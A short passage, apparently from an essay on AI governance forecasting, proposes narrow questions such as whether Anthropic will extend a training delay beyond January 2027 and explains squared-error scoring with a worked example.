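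Forecasters could instead ask narrower questions, such as whether Anthropic will extend its training delay beyond January 2027. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an extension a 20% chance would score 0.04 if Anthropic didn't extend the delay and 0.64 if it did. One question would reveal little, but a few dozen, covering several companies and decisions that require different degrees of sacrifice, would begin to show whose judgement of developers deserves weight before anyone has to rely on it for AGI.
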